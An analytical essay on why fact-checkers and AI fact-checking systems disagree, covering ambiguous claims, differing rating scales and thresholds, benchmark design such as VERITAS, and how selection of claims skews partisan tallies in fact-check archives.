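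The design removed several causes of disagreement. The researchers filtered out compound claims and those too vague to verify. They gave the raters the original question, the full answer and the date of the answer. Raters had only two possible verdicts and were to choose "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted the claim. Agreement on the roughly 300 claims in the final test, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was still only 0.39.

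Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly the experts applied the standard rather than to different views of the facts. For example, they note that experts may reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supports "most" in the claim that "most states openly say" the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit.

Some of this disagreement seems to come from how raters read the claim, as well as how strict they are. The UN has 193 members, so "most" requires at least 97. Raters have to decide whether a government that asks for more African seats on the council is saying that the council lacks legitimacy, and whether a joint statement counts for every government that signed it. A rater who says yes to both may count more than 97, while one who wants an explicit statement from each government may fall far short. Once they agree on a rule, they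 only have to count the governments, which is long but routine work.

The instruction to mark ambiguous claims "true" also affects the reference verdicts. Fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the benchmark's AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous or had a problem with its evidence. One answer included the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

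### Uscinski and Butler against Amazeen

Difficulties like these led Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, to reject much of what fact-checkers do. They argued that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and call predictions accurate or inaccurate before the event. They attributed both practices to an assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. Someone who assumes this will see a lie whenever a politician's claim conflicts with the apparent facts, and will overlook that politicians can genuinely disagree about facts.

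The pay-rise claim supports the complaint about compound statements. It combines a true part (the House voted for a 21% increase) with a false one (the money went to members' salaries), and a single grade doesn't show which part is false. Fact-checkers can partly address the problem with forecasts by checking whether a number is credible, as PolitiFact did with the Ohio ad. But this doesn't establish whether the forecast will come true, and readers may confuse the two verdicts.

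The claim that fact-checkers assume facts need no interpretation is harder to support. Before the 2012 election, PolitiFact was already asking whether a statement could be read another way. Its founder, Bill Adair, told the American Press Institute that this practice was partly a response to outside criticism. The Post's Glenn Kessler once withheld Pinocchios from a senator's questions about the 2012 Benghazi attack because he was "checking an opinion". Lucas Graves, who observed fact-checkers at work, also disputes the view that political debate is too value-laden for objective checking. His *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017) describes the practical methods they use to reach their findings.

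In her reply, *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen disputes the evidence behind Uscinski and Butler's 2013 argument. She objects that they drew examples from outlets that did not fact-check regularly or consistently, and that they gave no figures for some of their criticisms. She also points to the high agreement between fact-checkers and concludes that fact-checking has an important role as long as unambiguous deception continues.

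Amazeen is right that a set of bad examples can't show how common the problem is. But her conclusion covers unambiguous deception, while the 2013 argument is mainly about statements open to interpretation. High agreement on whether an ad contains something inaccurate doesn't show that these ambiguous statements have clear answers.

Uscinski made a similar point in his rejoinder, and warned that fact-checking may be a way of doing politics through journalism, a possibility that has to count against any benefits. Still, he separates verifiable facts from contestable claims, so he accepts that some political claims can be verified, and Amazeen does not argue that all of them can. The two seem to disagree mostly about how many claims can be verified.

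In a newer version of the objection, AEI's commentary calls "no evidence" verdicts opinions, since no human or AI can search everything. The criticism of the phrase is fair, but a fact-checker can answer it by saying where they looked. Others can check a statement like "The campaign gave us no evidence, and the state's records contain none."

### Telling a dispute about facts from a dispute about reading

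Two fact-checkers could find the source of their disagreement by comparing what they checked. Each writes down the exact proposition they checked, with a date and a description of what would make it false, and then judges the other's proposition. If they agree on both propositions, they had read the original statement differently. If they still disagree about the same proposition, they pool their evidence and judge it again. If they then agree, at least one of them had lacked evidence. Any remaining disagreement comes from how they weigh the evidence, how strictly they grade or what they value.

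The published articles on the pay rise and the Carson column already contain most of what this exchange would produce, and they show no dispute about the facts. For the Security Council claim, people would have to agree on a counting rule and then do the count.

The exchange would also test the arguments from 2013 and 2015. Many disagreements should remain after both steps if Uscinski and Butler are right about political claims in general, but few should remain if Amazeen is right, at least among the claims that fact-checkers choose. Testing Uscinski's suggestion that shared bias explains agreement would also require fact-checkers whose politics differ, because two people with the same assumptions may settle on the same reading without noticing another.

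People may find it hard to agree on what a statement claims. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes annotators who judged medical claims from social media. One patient wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which some annotators took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others skipping menstruation. The annotators still had trouble reaching consensus after the researchers added descriptions meant to narrow the possible interpretations. A politician's prepared statement may be clearer than these informal posts by laypeople, although politicians sometimes have reasons to be vague.

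### What an AI system can do with an unclear claim

One option is to split the claim into parts. *VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a method for finding unsupported statements in AI-generated text, uses the example of a company that "acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare". The purchase is one part and its purpose is another, and the claim is fully supported only if both are.

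*CoVer* (2026) sets out this approach more formally. A system divides a claim into sub-claims and retrieves a set of documents for each. Conflict can arise within a sub-claim, when some documents support it and others refute it, or between sub-claims, when one is supported and another refuted. The second kind occurs, for example, when a politician describes an event correctly but gives a false cause. The distinction is useful, but the system must still label the whole claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and none of these labels fits a claim that is true on one reading and false on another.

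Splitting a claim also creates new chances for error. If a claim has three parts and a system judges each correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all three right only 73% of the time (0.9³). *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports large gains from splitting when the system had matching evidence and reliable verdicts for each part. Without these, the gains shrank, and splitting sometimes made the results worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that how finely a system splits a claim also matters, and that no single policy helps every system.

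A system can also state the reading it adopts. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes adopting a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it, given the context. This works well for a pronoun with an obvious referent, but less well for Carson's "anyone", where two professional fact-checkers drew different conclusions from the same paragraph. Developers could survey readers about how they understand such a sentence, which would make part of the dispute an empirical question.

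If readers would interpret a claim differently, the system can give a verdict for each reading. *Truthful AI* (2021) suggests giving more weight to the readings that listeners are more likely to adopt. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest, but may not be if it means largest by volume. A system can use the weights to decide which reading to put first, but averaging the verdicts into one grade would lose information. Suppose 70% of readers think the pay-rise claim is about salaries and 30% think it is about House office budgets. The average would be near "mostly false", although the claim is false on the first reading and true on the second.

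In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) argues more broadly that AI-supported fact-checking can help people engage with several perspectives on contested matters. But a system may also present several perspectives on a question that has one plain answer, as the question about salaries did.

Finally, the system can decline to give a verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes instructions for a model to stop if a sentence contains no verifiable claim, or if the context leaves more than one reasonable meaning. But people disagree about what is verifiable. *AFaCTA* (2024) lists sentences from political speech and social media that experts classified differently, such as one saying that authoritarian impulses have been "echoing here at home for some time". Ordinary people's judgements can also be partisan. In a 2019 survey that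 Mettler and Mondak analysed, the more polarised people were, the more they tended to see their own side's statements as facts and the other side's as opinions. A system that learned from such judgements could be biased in which claims it declines to check.

### Datasets of ambiguous claims, and newer systems

Researchers have collected unclear claims for several years. *AmbiFC* (2021) pairs 10,897 claims with Wikipedia passages. For 15% of the claims, some passages support the claim and others refute it, typically because the answer depends on place or time. Many of the claims concern laws, films or sport, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to how often political claims are ambiguous. In *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, annotators could use the label "Claim Too Vague" for sentences such as "Ohio is the best state".

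*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) introduced LIAR-New, a dataset with labels for claims that lack context. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) explains that a statement is labeled Possible, Hard or Impossible depending on whether someone could judge it without more information. *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (2024) sorted the missing information into categories and had GPT-4 ask the user for it, which significantly improved the model's verdicts. The researchers had not yet tested this with real users, who might well be able to supply a missing date but often won't know what the politician meant.

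Ordinary benchmarks also contain unclear claims that aren't labelled as unclear. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), researchers used AI models to flag suspicious examples in a pool of 1,749 and inspected 344 by hand. They classed 159 as ambiguous, which is at least 9% of the pool. An AI system can lose points on such examples for choosing a reasonable reading that differs from the benchmark's.

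Newer systems can be too quick or too slow to reach a definite verdict. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) finds that models answer "refutes" too often on AVeriTeC, where "conflicting evidence" is one of the options. On social media posts about climate science, they tend to answer "not enough information" when the evidence supports a claim in different words. People also find such cases hard, and human annotators agreed 72% of the time on a sample of 40 (kappa = 0.55).

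*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists 33 claims that an AI system labelled "not enough information" even though it had found all the reference evidence and the reference verdict was "supported" or "refuted". In one case, the system treated the words "started living" as ambiguous even though it had the person's birth date. In at least two others, it correctly chose "refuted", but a later validation step withheld the verdict. A system can therefore be too cautious about ambiguity, so developers need to test whether it recognises plain claims as well as unclear ones.

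One claim often contains several possible disagreements, and what could settle one may not settle another:

| Claim | More evidence could settle | A stated reading could settle | Neither can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson on voter fraud | Whether he ever used the quoted words | Whether "anyone" means illegal immigrants, naturalised citizens or all Americans | Whether voter fraud should cost people their citizenship |
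| Congress's 21% raise | How much salaries and office budgets changed | Whether "raise" includes office budgets | Whether Congress deserved more money |
| "Most states" on the Security Council | How many governments have made such a statement | Whether a call for reform or a joint statement counts | Whether the council ought to give more states a say |
| The Ohio healthcare ad | How many people lose their insurance | Whether leaving a subsidy out of a bill counts as voting to "kick" people off insurance | Whether lower spending is worth the loss of coverage |
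| Voter fraud "undermined" elections | How many fraudulent votes people cast | Whether "undermined" means that fraud changed the winner | How much fraud a country should tolerate to keep voting easy |

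## Rating scales and the grades between true and false

Two fact-checkers can agree on what a statement means and on all the evidence, yet give it different grades. Their rating scales may have different grades, or one of them may be stricter. An AI system that has the facts right can therefore lose points because its grade differs from the one used to score it.

### The scales side by side

The table below compares three fact-checkers' scales with ClaimReview, a format for attaching verdicts to web pages so that software can read them. PolitiFact publishes its own definitions, and Ballotpedia reproduces those of the Washington Post. The Snopes definitions were in use in 2018 and are quoted in Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes*. The five ClaimReview values come from a copy of Google's guidance on the website of Huckabuy, a vendor.

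| ClaimReview | PolitiFact | Washington Post | Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, True | **True:** accurate, with nothing significant missing | **Geppetto check mark:** the claim turned out to be true | **True:** primary elements demonstrably true |
| 4, Mostly true | **Mostly True:** accurate, but needs clarification or more information | **One Pinocchio:** some omissions and exaggerations, but no outright falsehoods | **Mostly True:** primary elements true, but some lesser details may be wrong |
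| 3, Half true | **Half True:** partially accurate, but leaves out important details or takes things out of context | **Two Pinocchios:** significant omissions or exaggerations, possibly with some factual error | **Mixture:** significant elements of both truth and falsity |
| 2, Mostly false | **Mostly False:** has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | **Three Pinocchios:** significant factual error or obvious contradictions | **Mostly False:** primary elements false, but some lesser details may be right |
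| 1, False | **False:** not accurate | **Four Pinocchios:** "whoppers" | **False:** primary elements demonstrably false |
| No equivalent | **Pants on Fire:** not accurate, and ridiculous | | |

The rows match only roughly. The middle ones pair PolitiFact's ratings with the Post's as Chloe Lim did when she compared the two. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter (2017) that this pairing was too rigid, since One Pinocchio could correspond to Mostly True or Half True. Michelle Amazeen had also found little correspondence between the two scales, so she merged all degrees of inaccuracy in her study of campaign ads.

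Even grades with the same name can have different definitions. If a politician gets the main point right and a date wrong, the statement fits the Snopes definition of Mostly True. It doesn't quite fit PolitiFact's, which is for accurate statements that need clarification. PolitiFact has also renamed a grade without changing its definition. "Barely True" in an older version of its principles is "Mostly False" in the current one. An AI system that goes by the ordinary meaning of the words could easily read the old label as more favorable than the new one.

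Snopes also has labels for problems that don't fit on a scale from true to false. Miscaptioned is for a real photograph with a false description, and Misattributed is for a quotation credited to the wrong person. Unproven means that the evidence neither establishes the claim nor definitively disproves it.

Community Notes has only two classes. According to X's documentation for AI note writers, the writer classifies a post as either "misinformed or potentially misleading" or "not misleading". A writer who chooses the first must also give at least one reason from a list of seven, including factual errors, missing context, altered media and outdated information.

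Converting verdicts from one scale to another can introduce errors. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* warns that rating schemes differ in subtle ways, "particularly for intermediate values". The Post once entered its ratings backwards, according to a blog post from UMBC, a university in Maryland. It gave a claim it considered very false a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, which software would read as mostly true. Google dropped ClaimReview from its search results in 2025, but anyone can still use the format, and Poynter (2025) reports that some fact-checkers use it to supply cues to chatbots. A conversion error could still appear in an AI system's answers.

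### One grade for several questions

PolitiFact defines both False and Pants on Fire statements as inaccurate, and the only difference is that a Pants on Fire statement is also ridiculous. A system that rates a Pants on Fire claim as False has therefore judged its accuracy correctly and missed only how ridiculous PolitiFact found it.

PolitiFact has also given its Pants on Fire grade to a claim that nobody could check. In 2012 Harry Reid, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, said someone had told him that Mitt Romney had paid no taxes for ten years. Nieman Lab pointed out that it was almost impossible to find out whether Reid had been told this, and that nobody could know whether it was true without more evidence. The grade makes some sense under PolitiFact's rule that the burden of proof is on the speaker, but readers can't tell from it whether PolitiFact had disproved the claim or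 found no support for it. Snopes has a separate grade, Unproven, that it could have used for this claim.

A statement can also be graded Half True for two different reasons, either because part of it is wrong or because it is accurate but takes something out of context. The choice between Half True and Mostly False depends on whether the missing facts are "important" or "critical", and the definitions don't explain how to tell the two apart.

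The Post's ratings could depend on what the speaker had said before. Glenn Kessler's guide, which Ballotpedia quotes, allowed a higher Pinocchio rating for repeating a statistic that fact-checkers had already debunked. During Donald Trump's first term, the Post added a "Bottomless Pinocchio" for politicians who kept repeating a false claim, according to The Week's *Trump has made so many false claims that The Washington Post's fact-checker*. An AI system given only the sentence cannot determine how often the speaker has repeated it.

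### The same facts with different thresholds

Suppose accuracy were a single quantity from 0 to 100, with claims spread evenly over the range. Two fact-checkers always agree on a claim's accuracy, and both use five grades. The lenient checker's thresholds between grades are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the strict checker's are 30, 50, 70 and 90.

| Grade | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
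| False | 0–20 | 0–30 |
| Mostly False | 20–40 | 30–50 |
| Half True | 40–60 | 50–70 |
| Mostly True | 60–80 | 70–90 |
| True | 80–100 | 90–100 |

A claim with an accuracy of 45 is Half True to the lenient checker and Mostly False to the strict one. They also differ on claims between 20 and 30, between 60 and 70, and between 80 and 90. They agree on every fact but give different grades to 40% of all claims, always one grade apart.

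The lenient checker uses each grade for 20% of claims, so the two would agree on 20% by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement is therefore:

κ = (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50

These numbers are close to what Lim found for PolitiFact and the Post, which gave the same grade to 64% of statements, with a kappa of about 0.5. So two organisations could produce figures like Lim's without disagreeing about any facts.

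Fixed thresholds can't fully explain the mismatches, though, because neither outlet was always the harsher one. In the preliminary data that Poynter describes, the Post was harsher on three statements, which it gave Three Pinocchios and PolitiFact rated Half True. PolitiFact was harsher on four others, which it rated Mostly False and the Post gave only Two Pinocchios.

Mismatches in both directions would arise if fact-checkers read the statements differently or if their thresholds moved from case to case. Kessler spoke of a "fuzzy line" between Two and Three Pinocchios. The grades alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

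### What researchers gain and lose by merging grades

Suppose a researcher merges the five grades into two, counting Half True and above as "true". The lenient checker now divides the claims at 40 and the strict checker at 50, so they disagree only about the 10% in between. Agreement rises from 60% to 90%, and kappa from 0.50 to 0.80, even though neither checker has changed their judgment of any claim.

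The drawback is that very different claims get the same label. The lenient checker's "true" now covers everything from 40 to 100. The remaining disagreements also look more serious than they are, because a claim at 45 used to get neighbouring grades and now gets opposite ones.

Lim's preliminary paper had this problem. It reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", and headlines said that fact-checkers could not agree on what was true. Poynter pointed out that in no case had one organisation rated a statement entirely true and the other rated it entirely false. Lim had split both scales at the midpoint, and in at least seven cases the supposedly opposite ratings were adjacent.

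Merging also hides distinctions that matter in politics. Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?*, sorted verdicts from many organisations into False, Partly False, True and Unratable. People can do this fairly consistently. Three people sorted the verdicts written as long sentences, and their agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.817. But Yang and colleagues treat "Mostly False" and "Partly True" as synonyms, although a campaign would care a great deal which one it got.

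Two categories are enough to test whether an AI system recognises plain falsehoods, but not how well it handles exaggerated forecasts or statistics without context. Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org wrote in 2015 that many political claims don't fit neatly into fixed categories, and merging the categories makes the fit worse.

### Why a six-grade test rewards imitation

Keeping all the grades creates a different problem, because an AI system can score higher for sharing a checker's thresholds than for estimating accuracy well. Suppose a researcher scores two systems against the lenient checker above. The first estimates the accuracy of every claim exactly but uses the strict checker's thresholds, so 60% of its grades match the lenient checker's. The second uses the lenient checker's thresholds, but each of its estimates is five points too high or too low, at random. These errors can change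 a grade only when a claim is within five points of a threshold, and even then they do so only half the time, so 80% of its grades match.

The system that is wrong about every claim wins by 20 percentage points, because it has learned how strict the checker is.

PolitiFact's house style includes precedent as well as thresholds, because its editors consider past rulings on similar statements. A system trained on those rulings could learn to follow precedent without improving at checking facts. That is useful for a newsroom that wants an assistant to draft ratings in its own style, but it is little evidence of how well the system would judge claims for anyone else.

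Researchers could measure part of this effect. They could ask the system to rate each claim from 0 to 100, use half the claims to find the thresholds that best reproduce the fact-checker's grades, and score the system on the other half. If the score is much higher than when the system chooses the grades itself, many of its apparent errors were differences in strictness.

### VERITAS and its four separate judgements

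A more radical solution is to stop using a single grade. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, present a benchmark of 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations, many of them with images or videos. In place of labels like "half true" and "three Pinocchios", it has four judgements:

- **Media authenticity:** whether an image or video is genuine or fabricated.
- **Media contextualisation:** whether the claim presents the image or video in its correct context.
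- **Veracity:** whether the text of the claim is true.
- **Context coverage:** whether a technically true claim misleads by leaving out something crucial.

Each judgement is a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is not enough information. The overall score, called integrity, is the lowest of the last three scores. Authenticity doesn't count towards it, presumably because a post can show a fake picture and correctly call it fake. If the media context or the text clearly fails, the assessment stops there.

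Four language models read each published fact-check and scored the claim, and the benchmark uses the average of their scores. Rothermel and colleagues discarded claims on which the models' scores differed by more than 1. Only about 0.3% of the original fact-checks concerned claims that passed every criterion, so the researchers had AI models rewrite false claims into accurate ones until half of the claims in the benchmark were accurate.

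This scheme handles some awkward cases better than a single grade does. Reid's story about Romney, for example, could get a veracity score near 0, which would mark it as unproven rather than false. The scoring is also more sensible than counting exact matches, because it squares the distance between the system's answer and the reference. The penalty is 4 points for confusing true with false, but only 0.11 for missing by a third of a point.

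The scheme has no obvious place for a claim that definitely has one true part and one false part, because scores between −1 and 1 express uncertainty. Only 94 of the 25,000 claims have an overall score in the middle band. Missing context decides the result for 192 claims, about 1.5% of those that fail.

That is surprisingly few, given how much the middle grades at PolitiFact and the Post depend on omissions. This may be partly because most of the claims come from social media, where outright fabrications are common. The order of the steps probably contributes too, because if the models classify a half-true statement as false, they never check it for missing context.

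Rothermel and colleagues also asked people to score a sample of the claims. The benchmark's overall integrity scores matched the human annotators' on 97.5% of 204 claims when the researchers divided the scale into three bands, and on 69.1% with seven. However, the annotators had read the professional fact-check first, and in one round the researchers discarded annotations that differed by more than 1. The result shows that people and models understand the same article in much the same way, but not that fact-checkers working independently would agree on the four judgements.

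Some of the disagreement shifted to media authenticity, where people and the benchmark agreed only 72.8% of the time, even with three bands. The hard cases included unaltered footage of staged scenes and genuine screenshots of fabricated images. Careful people could disagree about whether these are "authentic".

Editors who make separate judgements also still have to apply thresholds. The Ohio healthcare ad didn't say that its figure of 490,000 was a projection. Two editors who agree on that still have to decide whether the omission is crucial, and because the lowest score determines the overall result, their answer determines whether the whole claim passes. But separate judgements make it easier to see what the editors disagree about than a single choice between Half True and Mostly True does.

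The number of bands also strongly affects AI systems' scores. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the right band for 77.1% of the newest claims when there were three bands, but for only 22.8% when there were seven. Anyone comparing accuracy figures from two benchmarks should first check how many bands each one uses.

### What format an AI verdict should take

Jackson considered grades subjective by nature and wrote that the difference between one and two Pinocchios is a matter of personal judgement. Bill Adair, who created the Truth-O-Meter, has had mixed views. In *Beyond the Truth-O-Meter*, written 11 years after PolitiFact's launch, he thought that the meter still worked for many readers but that it was time to move on from it. In the Duke Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), he agreed with Jackson "to an extent" but called the ratings a tremendous service to people who may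 not want to read 1,000 words.

Grades also force the writer to reach a conclusion, which Poynter lists among their advantages. This matters at least as much for AI systems as for reporters, since a chatbot can easily produce three balanced paragraphs without answering the question. Another advantage is that grades make it possible to compare claims. The American Press Institute observed in a 2015 study of correction formats, quoted by Ballotpedia, that written fact-checks can refute a claim decisively but don't allow systematic comparisons between claims or speakers.

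Cameron Martel's experiment with warning labels gives some support to short verdicts, but it tested warnings on false headlines, which are the easy case. It doesn't show how readers interpret "Half True", or whether a written correction would have worked better. To choose a format for mixed claims, a developer would need to show some readers a grade, others a one-sentence correction and others both. The developer would then need to ask them which parts of the claim were right and which were wrong, because sharing rates don't measure whether readers understood the verdict.

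The best default for an AI system is probably a short written verdict that starts with the conclusion. The British fact-checker Full Fact already does something similar. It assigns no grades and puts a written summary where ClaimReview expects a label, according to its *Basic Usage of Claim Review*. Google's guidance allows this as long as the start of the sentence conveys the meaning, because the display may cut off the rest. The format can be very compact, as in Community Notes, where a note has at most 280 characters and must link to a source.

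A verdict on the Ohio ad could read: "The claim is roughly right as a forecast, but it is not a count of actual losses. Husted voted for the law, and KFF estimated that 350,000 to 580,000 Ohioans could lose insurance." Editors who disagree about whether the ad deserves Half True or Mostly True could all accept this verdict.

If a developer also needs grades, for instance to sort thousands of claims, the system should give separate answers on whether a claim is accurate, whether it omits something crucial and whether the evidence is sufficient. The developer should also publish the definitions, with worked examples close to each threshold. Otherwise a chatbot's users can only guess how strict it is, whereas PolitiFact's regular readers can learn from its archive what Half True usually means.

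## Which claims get checked, and what that does to the record

Fact-checkers grade only a small part of what politicians say, and they mostly look for statements that might be wrong. An archive of their verdicts is a good place to find falsehoods, but it can't show how often a politician or a party tells the truth. This matters for AI systems because developers often train and test them on these archives.

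### How a claim reaches a fact-checker

PolitiFact chooses statements to check partly by asking whether they seem misleading or sound wrong. Its founder, Bill Adair, said in a 2009 television interview that it checks a statement if "we think that an elected official or talk show host is wrong" (quoted in Smart Politics, 2011, a University of Minnesota blog). Check Your Fact similarly aims to address claims that are "extremely misleading or surprising" (*Our Methodology*). According to Ballotpedia, FactCheck.org often drops a claim once it becomes clear that the claim is true. Some true statements therefore never enter the record even though a researcher has looked into them.

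Many claims come from outside the newsroom. PolitiFact estimated that readers suggest about a third of the claims it checks, according to Wagner (2018), who assessed it for the International Fact-Checking Network. The Washington Post asked its readers for tips on erroneous claims. PolitiFact describes partnerships in which Facebook and TikTok flagged posts they believed might be inaccurate. In these cases, someone is usually suspicious of the claim before a fact-checker starts work.

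Fact-checkers also check famous politicians more often. Eugene Kiely of FactCheck.org told RJI, a journalism institute in Missouri, that his staff review everything they can find that the president says or does. By October 2025 PolitiFact had published 1,124 checks of Donald Trump, according to its own count, cited by Graham (2025). Most members of Congress get no checks. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, found that 20% of members accounted for 90% of PolitiFact's checks of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Senator Bernie Sanders received more checks than the combined delegations of 22 states.

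Even very broad coverage can leave a one-sided record. According to Markowitz and colleagues, the Post tried to evaluate all of Trump's claims during his first term. But its database leaves out the true ones, so it can't be used to calculate what share of his statements were false.

### Two equally truthful parties

Suppose two parties each make 1,000 checkable statements, of which 200 are false. Fact-checkers check 5% of each party's true statements, 50% of Party A's false statements, and 25% of Party B's false statements.

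| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements made | 200 | 200 |
| True statements made | 800 | 800 |
| False statements checked | 100 | 50 |
| True statements checked | 40 | 40 |
| False share of the archive | 100 of 140 (71%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |

Every verdict in this archive is correct, but the archive makes both parties look far less truthful than they are, since only 20% of their statements were false. It also makes Party A look worse than Party B, although they were equally truthful.

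The general rule is easiest to write with odds, meaning the number of false statements for each true one:

odds in the archive = odds in speech × (share of false statements checked / share of true statements checked)

For Party A, this gives odds of 0.25 × (50% / 5%) = 2.5, or 71% false. For Party B, it gives odds of 0.25 × (25% / 5%) = 1.25, or 56% false.

The same percentages could also occur if fact-checkers selected statements from both parties at the same rates. Suppose they check 50% of false statements and 5% of true ones from each party, but Party B makes only 111 false statements in 1,000. They will then check about 56 false and 44 true statements by Party B, and the archive will again show 56% false. A reader who sees only the archive can't tell whether Party B was more truthful or the fact-checkers missed more of its falsehoods.

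### The dispute over partisan selection

For his Smart Politics analysis, political scientist Eric Ostermeier counted 511 statements that PolitiFact had rated from January 2010 to January 2011. PolitiFact checked current and former officeholders from the two parties about equally often (191 Republican statements and 179 Democratic), but it rated 39% of the Republican statements False or Pants on Fire, compared with 12% of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier suspected that PolitiFact was seeking out Republican falsehoods. He acknowledged that Republicans might have made more false claims, but said PolitiFact had offered no evidence that this explained its choice of statements.

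In his figures, the odds of a False or Pants on Fire rating were 74 to 117 for Republicans and 22 to 157 for Democrats, so the Republican odds were about 4.5 times as high. If the parties were equally truthful and the ratings were fair, PolitiFact's preference for checking false statements would have to be 4.5 times as strong for Republicans as for Democrats to produce this gap. If PolitiFact selected both parties' statements in the same way, Republicans' odds of making a false statement would have to be 4.5 times as high. Smaller differences in both selection and truthfulness could also explain the gap, since 2.1 × 2.1 is about 4.4.

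Ostermeier's data also include a result that doesn't fit a general hostility to conservatives. In a small sample of 85 statements by commentators and groups outside elected office, PolitiFact rated 31% of the liberal statements and 29% of the conservative ones False or worse. Ostermeier thought any bias was aimed more at Republican officeholders than at conservatives.

Other counts show similar gaps. In the Columbia Journalism Review, Lucas Graves reviewed tallies from 2009 to 2013 and found that Republican statements were consistently two to three times as likely as Democratic ones to get fact-checkers' harshest ratings. Researchers interpreted the pattern in opposite ways. The political scientist John Sides noted in 2009 that the choice of which claims to check might play a role, but concluded that opponents of health care reform had been more dishonest than its supporters.

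The conservative site NewsBusters still publishes such tallies. Its *Zero Lies!* (2026) reports that PolitiFact rated none of 11 Democratic statements Mostly False or worse in the first quarter of 2026, against 22 of 32 Republican ones. Eleven is a small sample. If PolitiFact usually gives such ratings to a quarter of the Democratic statements it checks, as in Ostermeier's data, a set of 11 would include none about 4% of the time. That is unusual, but critics who check every quarter will eventually find one like it.

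### How fact-checkers have replied

Adair told MinnPost that PolitiFact chooses claims by news judgement and reader curiosity, and that liberals had accused it of bias that same week (*Politifact responds to U researcher’s anti-GOP bias claim*, 2011). The MinnPost columnist pointed out that complaints from both sides don't show that the selection is even.

Holan (2018), PolitiFact's editor, gave a fuller defence in *PolitiFact is not biased*. She wrote that PolitiFact corrects falsehoods as it finds them, so it tends to check people more often if they make a series of inaccurate statements. That is a reasonable way to find falsehoods, but it makes the archive harder to interpret. Once PolitiFact has caught a politician in a few falsehoods, it will probably catch a larger share of the later ones, so a small initial difference between politicians can grow in the record.

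Adair has since said that Republicans lie more. In Policy 360's *Lying in Politics with Bill Adair*, a Duke University podcast from 2024, he admitted having lied to a television caller who asked him whether they did. He had answered that PolitiFact didn't keep score, but it did keep tallies by politician, and he knew that Republicans did worse. For a book on political lying, he and his researchers analysed ratings from PolitiFact and the Post, and Republicans still did worse after Trump was removed. Adair doesn't think the choice of claims to check explains the gap. He says PolitiFact's staff looked every day for false claims by both parties and found fewer from Democrats.

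Adair knows the newsroom well, so his account deserves some weight. But a fact-checker who expects more falsehoods from one party may become suspicious of its statements sooner. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers could be choosing different claims because they differ in how easily a statement makes them suspicious. Selection could be unequal for this reason even if everyone in the newsroom is trying to be fair.

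### What the number of checks can show

Greene and colleagues avoided one weakness of the earlier counts by including members of Congress whom PolitiFact had never checked. Their comparison accounted for leadership positions, news coverage, social media activity and the quality of the news sites members linked to. Party leaders received about two extra checks a year. Republicans received 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. That estimate is fairly uncertain, however. The data are compatible with up to 0.16 extra checks a year for Republicans, compared with an average of only 0.38 per member.

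Greene and colleagues conclude that selection is unlikely to create partisan bias in measures built on fact-checks. But they examined how often PolitiFact checked each member, not which statements it chose, so their data don't support a conclusion that broad. Ostermeier had also found nearly equal numbers of checks for the two parties, but an editor could check 100 statements from each party and still pick one party's worst statements and the other's best.

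The number of checks also depends on whom researchers include. Poynter reports that among about 10,000 PolitiFact articles, mostly from 2010 to 2017, 1.4 times as many were about Republicans as about Democrats. Greene and colleagues studied later years and only members of Congress, so both results can be right.

Wagner examined a random sample of about 50 PolitiFact checks and found no systematic bias in the choice of claims or the ratings. But a sample of published checks excludes any false statements that PolitiFact didn't check.

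### What data could separate bias from behaviour

MinnPost wrote that proving selection bias would require showing that PolitiFact pursued Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones. A record of the claims that editors considered and rejected would help test this. PolitiFact's staff have kept a spreadsheet of claims they might check, known as "the buffet", and Greene and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers document the statements they evaluate. Such a log would still omit statements that no reporter noticed.

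Checking whole speeches reduces this problem. In 2024 the New York Times went through one campaign speech by Trump and one by Kamala Harris and found 64 false or inaccurate statements in his and six in hers, according to Policy 360. A few missed sentences would not easily explain a gap that large, but one speech from each candidate is not enough to compare their parties.

Researchers can also change who judges. The newsletter Faked Up quotes a 2024 study in *Nature* which found that pro-Trump social media users shared far more links to low-quality news sites. The result held even when all-Republican groups judged the sites' quality. This is good evidence that a difference in behaviour can exist without biased judges, although the study concerns links shared by users, not statements by politicians.

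The most direct test would be to take a random sample of statements from each party and have fact-checkers research every one, including those that sound obviously true. If they rated 20% of one party's statements false and 11% of the other's, with 500 statements per party, the difference would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish between the two explanations in the example, provided the verdicts are fair to both parties.

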